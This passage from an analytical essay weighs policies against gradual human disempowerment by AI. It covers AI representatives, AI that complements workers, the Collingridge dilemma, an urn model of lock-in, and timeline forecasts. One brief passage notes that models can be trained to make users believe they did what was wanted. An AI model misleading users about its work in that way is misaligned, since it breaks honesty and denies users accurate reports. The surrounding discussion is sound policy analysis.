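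Another commenter on Greenblatt's post thought the representatives would come too late, because skilled people with large budgets will use AI better than everyone else until it is very good, and by the time skill no longer matters, most people will already have lost their influence. The commenter also asked what a representative could do for a worker with nothing left to bargain with. Someone else replied that the powerful are split into rival factions, which would often block one another's attempts to corrupt the system. This makes total capture less likely, but it doesn't give the worker any bargaining power.

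Experiments could settle part of this dispute. In Anthropic's office market, people represented by the weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice. Kulveit says his group tried to study how AI systems of different strengths negotiate, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. A funder could learn a good deal within a year by having AI representatives of different strengths bargain over rents or wages. The experiments could then test whether weaker representatives do better when they can bargain as a group.

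Tools that only inform people are easier to start. Longview suggests giving journalists, judges, legislators' staff and campaigners the equivalent of a balanced research team. This doesn't require mass adoption, and Longview argues that the market will probably supply too little of it. Developers could test within months whether such a tool describes opponents' positions in terms the opponents accept. The approach could backfire if most newsrooms relied on the same tool and shared its blind spot. It also assumes that journalists and legislators still have enough power to use what they learn.

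### Would AI that complements people help?

Douglas wants developers to build AI that works with people rather than replacing them. He suggests benchmarks that score a person and an AI as a team, interfaces that let them exchange more information, and research on how working with AI affects people. He recognises that it is harder to train a model to ask a question at the right moment than to train one that makes users believe it did what they wanted, and that tests with real users are expensive.

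One critic objected that full automation would follow anyway. Douglas answered that the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone may be the best time to prepare for what comes next, so it is worth lengthening. He also thinks companies aim at general-purpose agents partly because these are an obvious target, and that better alternatives would draw some investment away. His other reasons for improving collaboration between people and AI are that it would produce training data for friendlier AI, and that more research on it might reveal harm to users sooner.

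The critic considered the last two reasons sensible in principle but weak in practice, and rejected the claim about investment. The critic argued that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is often to make it more capable, which also makes it better at working alone. Successful products would also bring more money into AI as a whole, so any delay would be very small. Douglas conceded that his proposal makes the problem worse in some ways, but his best guess was that it is "basically necessary for a solution".

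Part of the disagreement is about which period matters. Suppose that people with AI would outperform AI alone from 2028 to 2031. If research on collaboration started that period a year earlier but also brought full automation forward by six months, the period would last three and a half years instead of three. People would have longer to work with AI on the problem, but six months less before full automation. That would help with research and the design of new institutions, which capable assistants can speed up, but not with changes that have to wait for fixed dates, such as elections.

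They also disagree about how much anyone can change the direction of AI development. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, Laine guessed that the share of the race towards autonomous agents due to culture and chance was closer to 50% than to 5%. A commenter replied that over 99% of the value of AI comes from automating work completely, because real jobs are full of rare cases that partial automation can't handle. If that is right, competition would quickly overwhelm any preference for complementary tools. But people would also stay employed until AI could handle those rare cases, so full automation may not be close even if the commenter is right.

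Companies can build AI that complements people, but nobody has shown that it delays replacement, so it doesn't yet qualify as an intervention against gradual disempowerment. Researchers could test it by giving a random half of 60 similar firms a tool designed for collaboration and the other half an autonomous agent, then comparing employment and staff's ability to correct errors after two years. Smaller design changes may be worth making regardless. For example, an interface could encourage people to write down their own ideas before asking a model anything. Boudreaux told RAND that he does this because he worries that he will accept whatever the model gives him.

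### Acting before the harm is clear

In 1980 David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) relates this to the "pacing problem", the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. Gradual disempowerment would make the dilemma worse, because by the time people understood the harm, they might have lost the power to correct it.

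Economists use coloured balls in an urn to show how early events can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The more common a colour becomes, the more likely it is that the next ball added will be that colour, which is a simple form of increasing returns. The share of white balls eventually settles, but it could settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

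Suppose that a white ball is a public office whose AI contract lets ministers change the system's rules, a black ball is an office without that right, and each new office copies an existing one at random. The expected final share of white offices always equals their current share. At the start it is 1/2, and persuading one more office to adopt the clause raises it to 2/3. After 100 more offices have joined, half of each kind, there are 51 white and 51 black, and one extra white office raises the expected share only to

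52 / 103 = 50.5%.

The same effort therefore achieves about half a percentage point instead of almost 17. Reformers would need 51 extra offices to get back to 2/3 at that stage.

Early success doesn't guarantee the outcome. With two white offices and one black, there is still a one-in-four chance that most offices end up without the clause. Unlike the urn, though, real governments can change every office at once. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night, because the state still had the authority and the staff to do it. How hard a choice is to reverse therefore depends on who keeps that authority.

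The effect of an intervention also depends on which part of the system it changes. In 1999 Meadows ranked twelve places to intervene in a system. Numbers such as taxes and standards came at the bottom, information flows ranked higher, rules higher still, and the system's goals near the top. On that scale, raising a panel's minimum size from two to three people is a weak measure, keeping records of AI decisions is stronger, and deciding who may rewrite the rules is stronger still. Kulveit's state that aims to empower its citizens would come close to the top.

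Meadows also warned that systems resist change most at their most powerful leverage points, though she considered her ranking of these points tentative. This resistance helps explain why the most tractable proposals often seem small relative to the problem, while there is no available way to carry out the ones that would be large enough. Rules about who can change the rules look like the best compromise, because a legislature can pass them and they affect many later decisions.

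Collingridge's response to his dilemma was to favour decisions that people can correct easily. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations maintain the human expertise, institutional knowledge and forums for deliberation they would need to take decisions back from AI. This costs money every year. For example, an office with 1,000 caseworkers might keep 50 deciding real cases without AI. A private firm whose rivals kept none would be under pressure to cut them, so private firms would need a rule requiring the measure, while a public office could pay for it from its budget. The measure is also useful when nobody is sure what form the danger will take.

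### Short and long timelines

How soon these choices become hard to change depends partly on how fast AI improves. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at software engineering that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In a later update, the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

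Mid-2028 is better seen as a date after which AI might improve much faster than as a deadline for protecting human influence, because an automated coder would not by itself run a benefits office or a court. The first revision came only three months after the group published its model and shifted the forecast by more than a year, so a plan that works only if the median is exactly right is a poor one.

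Changing contracts, budgets and existing regulations can be much faster than passing a new law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. A law proposed now that took as long would enter into force in early 2030. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration could plausibly happen within five years, and Foresight favours projects with concrete results in one to three years.

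The table shows how priorities might differ if most of the important choices became hard to change by about 2029 rather than only after 2040. The lead times are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time before it could work | If choices harden by 2029 | If they harden after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of government AI | 6–12 months through contracts | Start now, in the most powerful departments | Start now, then write it into law |
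| Tracking who can settle decisions | About a year | Audit a few critical bodies once | Build a long series that countries can compare |
| Minimum human participation | A year through existing powers, 3–5 years through new law | Use existing powers in courts, the military and power grids | Run trials first, then legislate |
| Tools for journalists and legislators | 6–18 months | Adapt existing models | Build independent public tools |
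| Personal representatives | 2–5 years | Study how unequal ones bargain | Test them as a public service |
| AI that complements people | 3 years or more | Low priority | Find out whether it delays replacement |

Nobody knows which column applies, so anyone choosing between quick and slow measures has to weigh the chance that the slow ones arrive too late. Suppose a quick measure is worth 1 unit no matter when choices become hard to reverse, and a slow law is worth 3 units but only if it arrives before then. If p is the probability that the law arrives too late, its expected value is 3 × (1 − p), which is more than 1 as long as p is below two-thirds. Someone who thinks short timelines are as likely as not should therefore still put some effort into legislation, provided the law really is three times as valuable. It would not be if competition eroded it soon after it passed.

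### When waiting is right

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson's case for waiting assumes that reformers will later be able to add 50 balls to the urn as easily as they can add one today. That could happen if the harm alarmed voters while voters still had power.

The urn also shows when better knowledge justifies a delay. Suppose reformers are unsure which kind of contract protects people, and there is only a 55% chance that the one they favour is right. If they persuade one office now, they raise the expected share of the better contract by 17 points if they are right and lower it by as much if they are wrong. The average gain is

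(0.55 − 0.45) × 16.7 = 1.7 points.

If they study the question while ten more offices join, half of each kind, a single office then moves the share by only 3.8 points. But if the study raises their chance of being right to 90%, the average gain is 0.8 × 3.8, or about 3.1 points, so they should wait. If the study takes until 100 offices have joined, even complete certainty gains them only half a point, so they should act on their first guess instead.

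Waiting is therefore reasonable when a study will finish soon, could change the decision, and concerns a measure that would be hard to undo. For example, a two-year trial could compare appeals panels of different sizes before a law fixed the number of members. The case for waiting doesn't extend to record-keeping, because the trial itself requires the records and a department can stop keeping them if they prove useless.

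Institutions must also still be able to act after the delay. If a ministry signs a ten-year contract in 2027 with no right to change the system's rules, it may have to wait until 2037 to use anything researchers learn from the trial.
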